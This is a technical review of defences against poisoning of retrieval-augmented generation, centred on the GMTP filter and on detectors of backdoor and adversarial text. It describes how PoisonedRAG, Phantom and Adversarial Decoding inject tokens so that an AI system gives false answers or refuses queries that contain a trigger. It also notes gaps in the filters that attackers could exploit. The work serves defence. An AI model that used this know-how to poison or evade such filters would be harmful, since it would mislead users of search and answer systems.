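*MSDT* (Roh, Cheng and Fang, 2022) uses masked language model scoring to defend against backdoor attacks, in which somebody tampers with a classifier's training so that it gives the wrong answer whenever a text contains a certain trigger. The triggers here are meaningless strings such as "tq" or "mb". MSDT removes each token of the input in turn, scores the remaining text, and deletes any token whose removal produced a score far from the average of these scores. An earlier defence, ONION, also removes one word at a time but measures the change in GPT-2's perplexity.

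Without a defence, the attack succeeded every time on all three datasets. The table shows how much each defence lowered the attack's success rate and the classifier's accuracy on clean text, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Fall in attack success: ONION | Fall in attack success: MSDT | Fall in clean accuracy: ONION | Fall in clean accuracy: MSDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 84.4 | 79.5 | 1.93 | 0.04 |
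| AG News | 47.7 | 78.0 | 0.44 | 11.33 |
| DBpedia | 42.3 | 84.0 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

MSDT was much better at stopping the attack on AG News, but it removed so many useful words from clean stories that accuracy fell from 94% to about 83%. Roh and colleagues tested only one classifier and one attack.

The method also depends on triggers being outliers, and each text had only one or five. Suppose half of a document's tokens are injected, with the same probabilities as before, and that removing a token does not affect the others. Removing a natural token raises the PLL by 0.7, and removing an injected one raises it by 9.2. The average rise is 4.95, and both kinds of token are equally far from it, so the test cannot separate them. In the Phantom attack, which puts 144 injected tokens in front of a short command, the natural tokens would be the outliers.

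GradMask, which Moon, Joty and Chi published in 2022, was designed to detect adversarial examples, which are legitimate texts in which an attacker has changed a few words or letters so that a classifier mislabels them. GradMask computes the gradient of the classifier's loss (its training error) for each word, masks the words with the largest gradients, and measures how much the classifier's confidence in its original answer changes. A large change suggests an attack. Kim and colleagues say GradMask inspired the use of gradients in GMTP.

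How well GradMask works depends on the classifier. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, tested it on news stories with four attacks. Its F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of attacks caught, was 0.90 to 0.97 when the classifier was BERT and 0.76 to 0.84 when it was an older convolutional network. Their explanation is that the older network is less confident to begin with, so masking a few words changes its confidence less.

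*Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) introduces a detector called MLMD. It masks one word, takes RoBERTa's three best replacements, and runs the classifier on the text with each replacement inserted. After doing this for every word, it calculates how often the classifier gave the same label as for the original text. These replacements often change the label of an adversarial example but usually not that of a legitimate text, because the attacker has pushed the adversarial text only just across the boundary between two labels, and replacing one of the changed words can push it back.

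Zhang and colleagues tested MLMD on 48 combinations of dataset, classifier and attack. In each test, half of the texts were legitimate and half were adversarial. Accuracy was 94% to 98% on news stories, 89% to 97% on long film reviews, and at most 90% on the much shorter SST-2 texts. MLMD needs three classifier runs for every word, or 129 for a news story of average length.

The 2025 paper introduces a successor, GradMLMD, which avoids most of this work by refilling only the 30% of words with the largest gradients. Zhang and colleagues had first found that at least 70% of the words in a text could be ignored without affecting MLMD's results, and the gradient identified these words fairly well, with an average overlap of 86%. In most of the 48 combinations, GradMLMD's F1 was no more than half a percentage point below MLMD's, and in some it was higher.

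They also found that detection became worse when they left the masked words blank instead of refilling them. Among detectors that left the blanks, masking one word at a time was about 6 points more accurate on average than masking several at once, as GradMask does. Each extra mask removes context, which makes even legitimate text harder to recognise. Further training RoBERTa on unlabelled text from the same source as the test documents raised accuracy by 1.4 points on average.

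A more recent detector, *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), replaces the gradient with ELECTRA, a model trained to spot words that another model has swapped in. ELECTRA processes the text once and gives each token a probability of being a replacement. RTD-Guard then masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities and checks whether the classifier's confidence changes. It had the best results in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and attack, although GradMask was often close behind. GPT-2 perplexity was far less reliable, especially when the attacker chose replacements that fit the context.

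Zhu and colleagues also explain a weakness of gradients. The words with the largest gradients in an adversarial example are often the ones the attacker changed, but in a legitimate text they are the words that carry the meaning, such as "wonderful" in a film review. Masking several of these words changes the classifier's confidence in a legitimate text too, and GradMask raised more false alarms when it could mask more words. RTD-Guard did not have this problem, because the least natural words in a legitimate text tend to be names, rare terms or connecting words, which matter less for classification.

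### From a class label to a ranking

*Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023) uses a benchmark of altered MS MARCO passages to test whether simple detectors can protect a search system. The passages were altered with three attacks. PRADA replaces important words with synonyms, PAT adds a short string of tokens at the start, and IDEM inserts sentences that connect the passage to the query. PAT and IDEM are both designed to keep the text fluent. The attacks target a re-ranker, a model that reads the query together with each candidate document and ranks the candidates. The benchmark has about 144,000 altered passages for training and 10,000 for testing.

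Chen and colleagues ran two tests. In one, half of the passages were altered, and they measured the share that each detector classified correctly, so guessing would give 50%. In the other, each query had up to 1,000 candidates, at most three of them altered, and the detector discarded suspicious ones before the re-ranker ordered the rest. They measured the result with MRR@10, the average across queries of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document, or 0 if there is none in the top ten. MRR@10 was 0.392 without an attack and 0.360 with the attack and no defence.

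| Detector | Accuracy on the balanced set | MRR@10 after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Spam score based on word counts | 59.2% | 0.122 |
| GPT-2 perplexity | 61.4% | 0.273 |
| Model of grammatical acceptability | 73.1% | 0.304 |
| RoBERTa trained on the attacks, document only | 98.0% | 0.384 |
| RoBERTa trained on the attacks, document and query | 99.4% | 0.345 |

The first three detectors did more damage than the attack. The perplexity filter caught about half of the altered passages but also discarded about a quarter of the originals. In a list of 1,000 passages, three of them altered, it would discard about 260 originals to remove one or two altered ones. On average, it discarded 0.31 relevant documents per query. When Chen and colleagues tuned the perplexity threshold to give the best ranking, the filter removed almost nothing and caught only 1.2% of the altered passages.

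Training on known attacks worked much better, but only for those attacks. A RoBERTa detector trained on PRADA was 99.8% accurate on PRADA and about 50% accurate on PAT and IDEM, no better than guessing. Giving the detector the query made it more accurate on the balanced set but worse in the ranking test. Chen and colleagues suggest that, because the altered passages were written to look relevant, the detector had partly learned to recognise relevance and so discarded genuinely relevant documents.

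The poor result for perplexity is consistent with Zhong and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 could separate their HotFlip passages almost perfectly from Wikipedia text, because those passages are much stranger than PRADA's synonyms or IDEM's sentences. The perplexity filter's accuracy also varied among these three attacks, at 74.5% on PRADA and 50.8% on IDEM. Chen and colleagues did not test masked-token probabilities.

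The detectors built for classifiers are difficult to use here because they rely on a class label, which a retriever doesn't have. MLMD counts how often the label stays the same, and GradMask and RTD-Guard measure confidence in it. A filter could instead mask a document's most influential words and measure how far its similarity to the query falls, but the similarity of a relevant legitimate document would also fall, because it comes from the words that match the query. For example, masking "Sauron" and "villain" in a passage about the villain of *The Lord of the Rings* would probably lower its similarity a great deal.

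Poisoned documents also differ from adversarial examples in how they are made. An adversarial example starts as a legitimate text with a correct label, and many attacks stop changing it as soon as the classifier makes a mistake, so replacing a single word can undo the attack. A poisoned document has no correct label to restore. HotFlip also keeps raising the similarity for a fixed number of rounds, even if the document would already reach the top ten. With 30 or more injected tokens, the document may well stay in the top ten after a filter replaces one of them.

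Kim and colleagues use a gradient, as GradMask does, but they take the gradient of the similarity and use it only to choose which tokens to examine. They then judge the document by the MLM's probability for those tokens, so a word that matters to the ranking does not count against a legitimate document if it is easy to predict from its context. In an article about Sauron, "villain" would probably pass this test, but "Sauron" might not if the rest of the passage made the name hard to predict. Names and rare terms were unimportant in Zhu and colleagues' classification tasks, but they are often exactly what search users are looking for.

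## How does GMTP choose tokens to mask and set its threshold?

GMTP examines the documents that a retriever has just fetched for a query, with BERT as its MLM. Kim and colleagues process each of the top k documents as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the query-document similarity at every token, and take its length.
2. Keep the tokens whose gradients are longer than the document's average. If there are more than N = 10, keep the ten with the longest gradients.
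3. Mask each of these tokens and read off the MLM's probability for the original.
4. Average the M = 5 lowest probabilities to get the P-score.
5. Remove the document if its P-score is below a threshold, τ.

### What the gradient picks out

For token t, with embedding e_t, GMTP computes

g_t = ‖∇_{e_t} sim(q, d)‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the ferry example, the gradient at "harbour" was (2, −1), so its length is √(4 + 1), or about 2.24. One backward pass through the document encoder gives the gradients for all the tokens.

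HotFlip chooses replacement tokens by comparing the direction of this same gradient with each candidate's embedding, whereas GMTP uses only the gradient's length. A long gradient means that a small change to the token's embedding could change the similarity a lot. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the token contributes strongly to the similarity. That is reasonable but not guaranteed, since a token could contribute strongly and still have a short gradient if small changes to its embedding made little difference.

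Suppose that the ferry sentence, with "sweaters" in place of "harbour", comes up for a query about school uniforms, and that the gradients have these invented lengths:

| The | ferry | leaves | the | sweaters | at | seven | every | morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The average is 0.67, so GMTP keeps only "ferry" and "sweaters". In a passage of 100 or 200 tokens, dozens may be above the average, in which case GMTP keeps only ten of them. For a query about ferry timetables, the gradients would be different and GMTP might select "ferry", "seven" and "morning". The same document can therefore have different P-scores for different queries.

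To test how well the gradient selects tokens, Kim and colleagues measured the share of selected tokens that the attacker had injected in PoisonedRAG, Phantom and Adversarial Decoding. In Adversarial Decoding, an attack by Collin Zhang, Tingwei Zhang and Vitaly Shmatikov (2024), a language model proposes tokens and the attacker selects them for naturalness as well as similarity.

| Retriever | Attack | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
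|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | PoisonedRAG | 0.859 | 0.860 | 0.865 |
| DPR | Phantom | 0.901 | 0.901 | 0.932 |
| DPR | Adversarial Decoding | 0.910 | 0.954 | 0.786 |
| Contriever | PoisonedRAG | 0.915 | 0.911 | 0.925 |
| Contriever | Phantom | 0.971 | 0.893 | 0.950 |
| Contriever | Adversarial Decoding | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.954 |

The range is 0.79 to 0.95 with DPR and 0.89 to 1.0 with Contriever. This is more than the P-score requires. If GMTP selects ten tokens and 86% of them are injected, eight or nine injected tokens are available to fill the five lowest places.

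Some of these figures are weak evidence that the gradient finds injected tokens, though, because most of the document is injected anyway. A Phantom document has 144 injected tokens and a command of about 18 tokens, so a filter that picked tokens at random would have a precision of about 0.89. The three Phantom results with DPR are barely higher. PoisonedRAG is a better test. Selecting tokens by gradient had a precision of at least 0.86 there, while random selection would have a precision of about 0.5 if the false paragraph is about as long as the 30 injected tokens. Kim and colleagues do not compare their selection with a random one, or with masking every token, so it is unclear how much of GMTP's performance comes from the gradient and how much from the MLM.

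### Setting the threshold

P-scores vary between collections, so Kim and colleagues calibrate the threshold on legitimate documents from the collection that the filter will protect. They sample K = 1,000 training queries, each with a document known to be relevant to it, and compute the P-score of each pair. The threshold is a fraction λ of the average:

τ = λ × (1/K) × Σ P-score_i

The default λ is 0.1. For NQ with DPR, the average was 0.225, so τ is 0.1 × 0.225 = 0.0225. A sample of 1,000 seems large enough, since using 10,000 changed the result by less than 1%.

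Because an operator may not have a thousand queries with known relevant documents, Kim and colleagues repeated the calibration with randomly chosen documents. The table gives the average P-score for each kind of calibration, and τ is a tenth of that average.

| Dataset | DPR, relevant documents | DPR, random documents | Contriever, relevant documents | Contriever, random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
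| NQ | 0.225 | 0.075 | 0.249 | 0.084 |
| HotpotQA | 0.280 | 0.349 | 0.297 | 0.361 |
| MS MARCO | 0.176 | 0.129 | 0.240 | 0.168 |

Random documents lower the threshold by about two thirds on NQ and by 27% to 30% on MS MARCO, but raise it by more than a fifth on HotpotQA. Kim and colleagues do not explain why the direction differs.

The filter still worked with these thresholds, with a filtering rate of at least 0.98 for every combination of attack, dataset and retriever. The effect on legitimate text was small and in the expected direction. With Contriever and no attack, on the queries used to test Phantom, nDCG@10 rose from 0.402 to 0.416 on NQ and from 0.332 to 0.365 on MS MARCO, where the threshold had fallen. It fell from 0.497 to 0.495 on HotpotQA, where the threshold had risen. The printed results for DPR seem to have their attack and dataset labels swapped, but they follow the same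 pattern once rearranged.

Calibration can be this rough because the poisoned documents in these tests score so low. With DPR on NQ, PoisonedRAG documents had an average P-score of about 0.0002, less than a hundredth of the standard threshold and far below the threshold set from random documents. The margin is narrower in other tests, such as Contriever on HotpotQA, where Adversarial Decoding documents averaged 0.0057, about a fifth of the 0.0297 threshold.

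### A fraction of the mean compared with a percentile

Many other filters set their thresholds at a percentile of legitimate documents' scores. Kumar and Sahaym examined several of them in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), a survey and test of defences against RAG poisoning. In their tests, a perplexity filter removes any document more surprising than 99% of the legitimate ones in a calibration sample, for a target false-positive rate of 1%.

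GMTP's threshold rule doesn't fix the false-positive rate, the share of legitimate documents it removes. For example, two collections could have the same average P-score of 0.225, and so the same threshold of 0.0225. If every legitimate document in the first scored between 0.20 and 0.25, GMTP would remove none of them. If 90% of those in the second scored 0.249 and the other 10%, perhaps lists of chemical names, scored 0.01, GMTP would remove that 10%. An operator therefore has to measure the false-positive rate separately, as Kim and colleagues did.

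Setting the threshold at a percentile does not guarantee that a filter removes the intended share of legitimate documents either. When Kumar and Sahaym aimed for 1%, the perplexity filter removed 0.3% and a filter called DRS removed 10.3%.

One advantage of using the mean is that an attacker can hardly move it. If 2% of the calibration documents were poisoned and had P-scores near zero, the mean and τ would both fall by about 2%. A threshold set at the 1st percentile of scores would drop to the level of the poisoned documents and catch almost none of them. Kumar and Sahaym avoid this problem by assuming that the calibration sample contains no poisoned documents.

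They also show why a filter needs a good threshold as well as good scores. They padded poisoned medical documents with shuffled words to match the length of legitimate ones, then tested their own detector on them. In about 95% of pairs of one poisoned and one legitimate document, the poisoned one still scored as more suspicious. But with its original threshold, the detector missed 98.6% of the poisoned documents. A new threshold that allowed 5% false positives cut this to 32.1%.

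They did not run GMTP, but it could fail in the same way. If an attack raised the P-scores of poisoned documents from 0.0002 to 0.03, their scores would still be well below the average for legitimate documents, but GMTP would keep them all.

### Two documents

The table applies the NQ threshold of 0.0225 to two invented documents, each with ten selected tokens. Document A has at least five injected tokens among the ten. Document B has only four, and its natural tokens all have a probability of at least 0.4.

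| | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Second lowest | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Third lowest | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Fourth lowest | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Fifth lowest | 0.0001 | 0.4 |
| P-score | 0.0001 | 0.08 |
| Decision | remove | keep |

Document A scores less than a hundredth of the threshold. Document B has almost as many injected tokens but scores more than three times the threshold, because its one natural token accounts for almost all of the total. Making its four injected tokens even less probable would not bring the score below the threshold.

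GMTP removes a document when its five lowest probabilities add up to less than 0.1125 (5 × 0.0225), so it keeps any document in which one of those five is above 0.1125. The least predictable natural token in document B has a probability of 0.4. If that probability were 0.1, the document's P-score would be 0.0201 and GMTP would remove it.

The same rule protects legitimate documents. An article with four rare surnames and otherwise ordinary wording will pass if its fifth-lowest probability is above 0.1125. GMTP cannot distinguish such an article from Document B using these probabilities alone.

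### What N, M and λ trade

N limits how many tokens GMTP examines. Adding candidates while M stays at 5 can only lower the P-score or leave it the same, because a new token enters the lowest five only if it is less probable than one already there. A larger N makes the filter more likely to find injected tokens, but also more likely to pick up rare words in a legitimate document. Kim and colleagues varied N and M using PoisonedRAG on NQ with DPR. They found that higher values of N could give the best results but risked including important words from legitimate documents, and they recommend a moderate value.

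M has the opposite effect, since averaging over more of the selected tokens can raise the P-score but never lower it. With M = 4, Document B would score 0.0001 and GMTP would remove it. But GMTP would also remove the article with four surnames if those names were just as improbable. Kim and colleagues saw this trade-off when they varied M.

For the same attack, averaging only the lowest probabilities separates poisoned documents from relevant ones much more clearly. Over all the selected tokens, the mean masked-token probability was 0.58 for relevant documents and 0.09 for poisoned ones, a ratio of about six. Over the lowest five, it was 0.29 and 0.0002, a ratio of more than a thousand. The poisoned mean over all the selected tokens is as high as 0.09 because GMTP also selects some natural tokens, and a few predictable ones can raise the mean substantially.

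Changing N or M also changes the P-scores of the calibration documents. Recalibrating after raising N will lower τ, which cancels part of the effect of the higher N.

λ moves the threshold directly. At λ = 1, τ would be the average P-score of a relevant document, and Kim and colleagues found that this removes too many relevant documents. It would be worse for legitimate documents that are not relevant to the query, which in the PoisonedRAG test on NQ had an average P-score of only 0.18. Catching Document B would take a λ of about 0.36, and GMTP would then also remove every legitimate document that scores below 0.08.

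Kim and colleagues recommend a λ of at least 0.1, because at those values the filtering rate was above 0.9 for all their datasets and attacks. A much smaller λ could miss some poisoned documents, because a few score much higher than the rest, even where the average score is as low as 0.0002.

An operator choosing λ needs poisoned documents as well as legitimate ones to measure its effect on the filtering rate. Kim and colleagues do not describe a separate set of queries for this choice, so the default λ may suit their test attacks better than others. By contrast, Yin, Qi and Cheng tuned their filter, *ProGRank* (2026), on 20% of their queries and tested it on the remaining 80%.

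Yin and colleagues also ran the released GMTP code as a comparison. They kept N = 10 and M = 5 but list a "remove-lambda" of 1.0. If this is the λ in the formula, their threshold was ten times the default and would have removed far more legitimate text. They also list an "adaptive quantile" of 0.6, although the published formula has no quantile. They may therefore not have tested the same filter as Kim and colleagues.

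### What the printed algorithm leaves open

The printed algorithm loops through the selected tokens, replacing each with the mask symbol and computing the MLM's probability for the original token. It has no step that restores a token before masking the next, so as written, the masks accumulate. Kim and colleagues say they "iteratively mask" each selected token, which could mean either this or masking each token while leaving the others intact. It is unclear which procedure produced their results, so it is worth checking the released code before reimplementing GMTP.

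Whether GMTP restores each token before masking the next matters most for legitimate documents. If it does, the MLM always has the rest of the document as context. If it doesn't, the MLM has to predict the tenth token with nine others hidden, and those nine are likely to include the words that would have helped most. In an article about San Francisco, "Francisco" is easy to predict after "San", but much harder if "San" is still masked. Without restoring, the result would also depend on the order in which GMTP masks the tokens. Injected tokens would be affected less, because their neighbours don't help to predict them.

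Leaving the masks in place would also make it harder to predict the pieces of rare words that the tokenizer splits. Because GMTP restores each token before masking the next, each piece of "souvenir" is easy to predict from the other two. If the masks stayed, the first piece masked would still have both other pieces as context, but the second would have only one and the last would have none.

Calibration would offset part of the difference, since τ is set from P-scores computed the same way. But scores would still drop more for documents in which the selected words depend on one another, so restoring each token seems safer.

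Masking several tokens together makes sense when the aim is to remove their influence. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) draws M tokens from the N with the largest gradients and masks them all, in the hope of hiding the attacker's changes. It then gives the result to a text classifier. GMTP uses masks to measure how well a token fits, which requires the surrounding words.

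The P-score formula also assumes that GMTP has selected at least five tokens. In the ferry sentence, only "ferry" and "sweaters" had above-average gradients. If their probabilities are 0.3 and 0.0000002, dividing the sum by two gives 0.15 and dividing it by M = 5 gives 0.06. Both scores are above the NQ threshold, so GMTP would keep the document either way. If the probability of "ferry" were 0.1, the scores would be 0.05 and 0.02, and GMTP would keep the document with the first and remove it with the second. Passages of normal length should rarely have fewer than five selected tokens.

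GMTP selects tokens with the retriever and scores them with the MLM, so the two models need to split the text in the same way. BERT is a convenient choice of MLM because DPR and Contriever are based on it. The filter worked about as well with RoBERTa, which uses a different tokenizer, but Kim and colleagues do not explain how they matched its tokens to the retriever's.

### What an operator needs

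GMTP requires no training, but it needs access to the retriever's internals to compute gradients. An operator who rents a retriever through a service that returns only vectors doesn't have that access. The retriever's design matters less. Kim and colleagues also ran GMTP with ColBERT, which compares the individual tokens of the query and the document instead of one vector for each, and GMTP removed more than 95% of the poisoned documents.

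Yin and colleagues designed a version of ProGRank that computes gradients on a substitute model, for operators who can't access their retriever. Kim and colleagues did not test GMTP with a substitute. Tokens injected to fool one retriever rarely work against another, so using a substitute's gradients might well lead GMTP to mask other tokens.

GMTP also needs a query, because it differentiates the similarity between the query and the document. As published, it therefore can't screen documents as they enter the corpus.

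Finally, GMTP needs a sample of documents for calibration, preferably with queries to which they are relevant. An operator should recalibrate after changing the retriever or the MLM, since both affect the P-score, and whenever the kind of text in the collection changes substantially. With DPR, for example, a threshold calibrated on HotpotQA would be about 60% too high for MS MARCO.

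## How many poisoned documents does the method catch?

In the main tests by Kim and colleagues, GMTP removed between 96.7% and 100% of the poisoned documents that the retriever had returned. They tried three attacks on three collections with two retrievers, and GMTP removed all of them in 12 of the 18 combinations. A GPT-2 perplexity filter did about as well on two of the attacks and much worse on the third.

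### The test

The three collections, all from BEIR, are NQ (about 2.6 million documents), HotpotQA (5.2 million) and MS MARCO (8.8 million). Kim and colleagues drew 200 test queries at random from each. Their retrievers were DPR, trained on NQ, and a version of Contriever with extra training on MS MARCO.

For PoisonedRAG, Kim and colleagues wrote five documents per query, all supporting the same false answer, for a total of 1,000 documents per collection. Phantom and Adversarial Decoding had only five documents each. These documents contained an instruction to refuse to answer and targeted queries that contain "iPhone". Few ordinary queries contain that word, so they added it to the end of each test query.

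Poisoned documents could therefore appear in the results at most 1,000 times per test, either from 1,000 documents with one target query each or from five documents with 200 target queries each. Each cell in the table gives the number of appearances without a defence, followed by GMTP's filtering rate.

| Retriever | Attack | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | PoisonedRAG | 773; 1.000 | 903; 0.999 | 773; 0.999 |
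| DPR | Phantom | 145; 1.000 | 447; 1.000 | 246; 1.000 |
| DPR | Adversarial Decoding | 84; 1.000 | 133; 1.000 | 70; 1.000 |
| Contriever | PoisonedRAG | 1,000; 0.990 | 1,000; 0.987 | 1,000; 0.994 |
| Contriever | Phantom | 964; 1.000 | 934; 1.000 | 910; 1.000 |
| Contriever | Adversarial Decoding | 203; 1.000 | 215; 0.967 | 94; 1.000 |

Contriever returned every PoisonedRAG document, so half of each top ten was poisoned. DPR returned fewer of them, possibly because it encodes queries and documents with separate networks and HotFlip uses only the document encoder's gradient. Adversarial Decoding was much less successful against both retrievers. Kim and colleagues suggest that the trigger attacks do worse because the same five documents have to match every query, and because the word "iPhone" also brings up genuine documents about iPhones.

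Across all 18 tests, poisoned documents appeared 9,894 times without a defence. Based on the filtering rates, about 38 of those appearances remained after GMTP, all but two of them with Contriever.

So few poisoned documents got through because their P-scores were far lower than those of legitimate documents. With DPR, poisoned documents averaged at most 0.0006 and legitimate ones 0.14 to 0.34. With Contriever, poisoned documents averaged at most 0.0057 and legitimate ones 0.18 to 0.34. The gap was narrowest for Adversarial Decoding on HotpotQA with Contriever, where legitimate documents that did not help to answer the query scored about 50 times higher than poisoned ones. In every other test, they scored more than 100 times higher.

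With a threshold of 0.0249, the method missed about ten of the 1,000 PoisonedRAG documents for Contriever on NQ. The average P-score of the 1,000 documents was 0.0018, so each missed document scored at least 13 times the average.

### Five documents and one trigger

The rates for the two trigger attacks are less certain than they look. Phantom's 964 appearances on NQ with Contriever come from five documents, retrieved repeatedly for different queries. A document's P-score can change with the query, so the appearances amount to more than five results but far fewer than 964 independent ones. Even if 45% of all Phantom documents could get past GMTP, a random sample of five would contain none of them about one time in 20.

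Kim and colleagues do not state whether they made a new set of five documents for each collection and retriever. If they did, there were 30 Phantom documents, and the method could have caught all of them even with a true miss rate of nearly 10%. The seven Adversarial Decoding appearances that survived on HotpotQA could all be of a single document.

Every trigger test also uses the same trigger word, "iPhone". This is a distinctive brand name, and an attacker who targets a more common word might inject different tokens. Testing 20 triggers with five documents each would have been more informative than testing one trigger on 200 queries.

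PoisonedRAG provides much better evidence. The two retrievers returned its documents 5,449 times, and about 31 of these results (0.6%) remained after filtering. The documents cover 200 subjects in each collection. They are not fully independent either, since five of them share each false answer, but if the filter failed on any common type of document, these results would probably show it.

Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of RAG defences and found that in at least eight, the poisoned documents contained the target question word for word, so a detector could score well just by looking for the question. In another five, the poisoned text stood out by its length or by repeating the same passage several times. They class the GMTP evaluation as one of only two that used documents without the question in them.

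However, they list the optimised tokens as the telltale feature that replaces the question. Kim and colleagues' test documents all contain the feature that GMTP was designed to find, so the high filtering rates apply to documents with injected tokens, not to poisoned documents in general. Kumar and Sahaym also note that PoisonedRAG's released code starts the white-box attack from the question itself, whereas Kim and colleagues started from 30 mask tokens. Text that starts as the question is already similar to it, so HotFlip might leave some of the question's words in place, and an MLM could predict those words more easily.

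### Perplexity and vector length

For comparison, Kim and colleagues ran two simpler filters. One removes documents with a GPT-2 perplexity above 200. They chose 200 because earlier work on MS MARCO had found that text made with HotFlip always had a perplexity above 1,000. The other removes documents with unusually long vectors, meaning those longer than 1.7 for Contriever or 13 for DPR.

The perplexity filter had a filtering rate of 0.996 to 1.0 on PoisonedRAG and Phantom, which both use HotFlip. It also left better search results than GMTP. PoisonedRAG lowered Contriever's nDCG@10 on HotpotQA from 0.604 to 0.237. The perplexity filter brought it back to 0.602, but GMTP only to 0.508, because GMTP discards more legitimate text. On these numbers, the perplexity filter would be the better choice for an operator who expects only HotFlip attacks of this kind.

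Adversarial Decoding changes the picture:

| Retriever | Filter | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | Perplexity | 0.548 | 0.617 | 0.210 |
| DPR | Vector length | 0.000 | −0.023 | −0.014 |
| DPR | GMTP | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Contriever | Perplexity | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.021 |
| Contriever | Vector length | 1.000 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| Contriever | GMTP | 1.000 | 0.967 | 1.000 |

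The perplexity filter caught between 2% and 87% of these documents. The range is wide partly because there were only five documents. Perplexity depends only on the text, so the filter either always removes a given document or never does, and the rate depends on how often the retriever returns the documents that the filter removes. On MS MARCO with Contriever, the filter lowered the number of appearances from 94 to about 92, so the documents it could detect were presumably ones that Contriever seldom returned.

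GMTP has an obvious advantage here, since perplexity averages over the whole text and the refusal instruction is normal English. Kim and colleagues suggest that even tokens chosen partly for naturalness remain improbable because they must also raise the similarity. But unlike the perplexity filter, GMTP also uses context from both sides, scores only tokens with long gradients and averages only the lowest five probabilities. Kim and colleagues did not test, for example, whether a GPT-2 filter that averages only the five most surprising tokens would perform similarly, and it might close much of the gap.

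The choice of thresholds also favours GMTP. Kim and colleagues calibrated GMTP's threshold separately for each collection and retriever, but kept the perplexity threshold at 200 throughout. With no attack, the perplexity filter changed nDCG@10 by at most about 0.01 at that setting, so they probably had room to lower the threshold and catch more poisoned documents. A fairer comparison would set both filters to discard the same share of legitimate text.

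But a lower threshold may not help much against fluent text. Kumar and Sahaym tested a perplexity filter on the documents from PoisonedRAG's black-box version, which contain no tuned tokens. On NQ, the filter missed all of them at its original threshold. When they let it remove 5% of legitimate documents, it still missed 81% of the poisoned ones. GMTP might also have trouble with these documents, but Kim and colleagues did not test it on them.

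The vector-length filter worked only with Contriever, which has a bias toward long vectors that HotFlip exploits. There it caught at least 95% of the documents from every attack but also discarded a lot of legitimate text. With DPR, the filter caught almost nothing. Its only filtering rate above 0.02 was 0.134, for Phantom on MS MARCO, and this may be a copying error, since the nDCG@10 printed next to it is also 0.134. Many retrievers, including the one Kumar and Sahaym used, scale every vector to the same length, which makes such a filter useless.

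### Other models

GMTP does not seem to depend specifically on BERT, since replacing BERT with RoBERTa made little difference. With RoBERTa as the language model and DPR as the retriever, GMTP removed every poisoned document in eight of the nine tests and 99.9% in the other, PoisonedRAG on MS MARCO.

On NQ with ColBERT as the retriever, GMTP removed all the Phantom and Adversarial Decoding documents but only 95.7% of the PoisonedRAG ones. That was its lowest filtering rate for PoisonedRAG at the attack's full length of 30 injected tokens. Its rates for PoisonedRAG were next lowest with Contriever and highest with DPR. The differences are small, but testing only with DPR would make GMTP look slightly better than it is.

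All three retrievers are fairly old and have BERT-sized encoders. Kim and colleagues report no results for retrievers built from large language models. The odd multilingual strings in Li and colleagues' 2026 tests suggest that GMTP could also work with such retrievers, if an operator can match the retriever's tokens to those of the MLM.

### What happens to the answers

A high filtering rate is useful only if the system then answers correctly. Kim and colleagues gave the documents left after filtering to Llama2-7B-Chat, a small language model from 2023, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer agreed with the correct one. For PoisonedRAG, GPT-4o also judged whether the answer agreed with the attacker's target answer.

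They compared GMTP with two defences that act later. TrustRAG groups the retrieved documents into clusters, removes any suspiciously dense cluster, and then combines the remaining text with information the language model learned in training. RobustRAG has the model respond to each document separately, discards keywords that appear in few of the responses, and builds an answer from the rest. The table shows the results for PoisonedRAG. Each cell gives the attack success rate and then the accuracy, both in per cent.

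| Retriever and dataset | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG | GMTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR, NQ | 80.0; 18.0 | 54.0; 26.5 | 11.5; 38.0 | 3.5; 60.0 |
| DPR, HotpotQA | 89.5; 7.0 | 86.0; 7.0 | 16.5; 24.0 | 7.5; 34.5 |
| DPR, MS MARCO | 72.5; 24.0 | 46.0; 19.5 | 14.0; 26.0 | 4.5; 47.0 |
| Contriever, NQ | 84.5; 10 | 68.0; 16.5 | 10.0; 37.5 | 4.5; 59.5 |
| Contriever, HotpotQA | 84.5; 10.5 | 82.0; 11.5 | 14.0; 24.5 | 9.5; 41.0 |
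| Contriever, MS MARCO | 69.5; 28.0 | 54.5; 24.5 | 13.0; 39.0 | 5.0; 60.5 |

GMTP had the lowest attack success rate and the highest accuracy in every row. RobustRAG did badly because it relies on false information being rare among the retrieved documents. With Contriever, five of the ten documents supported the attacker's answer, so that answer's keywords were common.

The attack success rates for GMTP probably overstate how often the attack works. With DPR on NQ, GMTP removed every poisoned document, yet seven of the 200 answers (3.5%) still agreed with the attacker's. On HotpotQA, about one poisoned document remained, but 15 answers agreed. Nearly all of these must be the language model's own mistakes or errors by the judge. Kim and colleagues do not report how often such agreement occurs without an attack. If it occurs as often with TrustRAG, part of TrustRAG's attack success rate is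 also unrelated to the attack.

The accuracy figures are also noisy. In the Phantom test on MS MARCO with Contriever, GMTP removed every poisoned document, so the answers should be nearly the same with and without the attack, but accuracy was 53.5% without it and 46.0% with it, a difference of 15 queries. In the first row of the table, accuracy was 3.5 points higher under attack than without it. Differences of a few points between defences therefore mean little, but GMTP leads TrustRAG by 10.5 to 22 points in the table.

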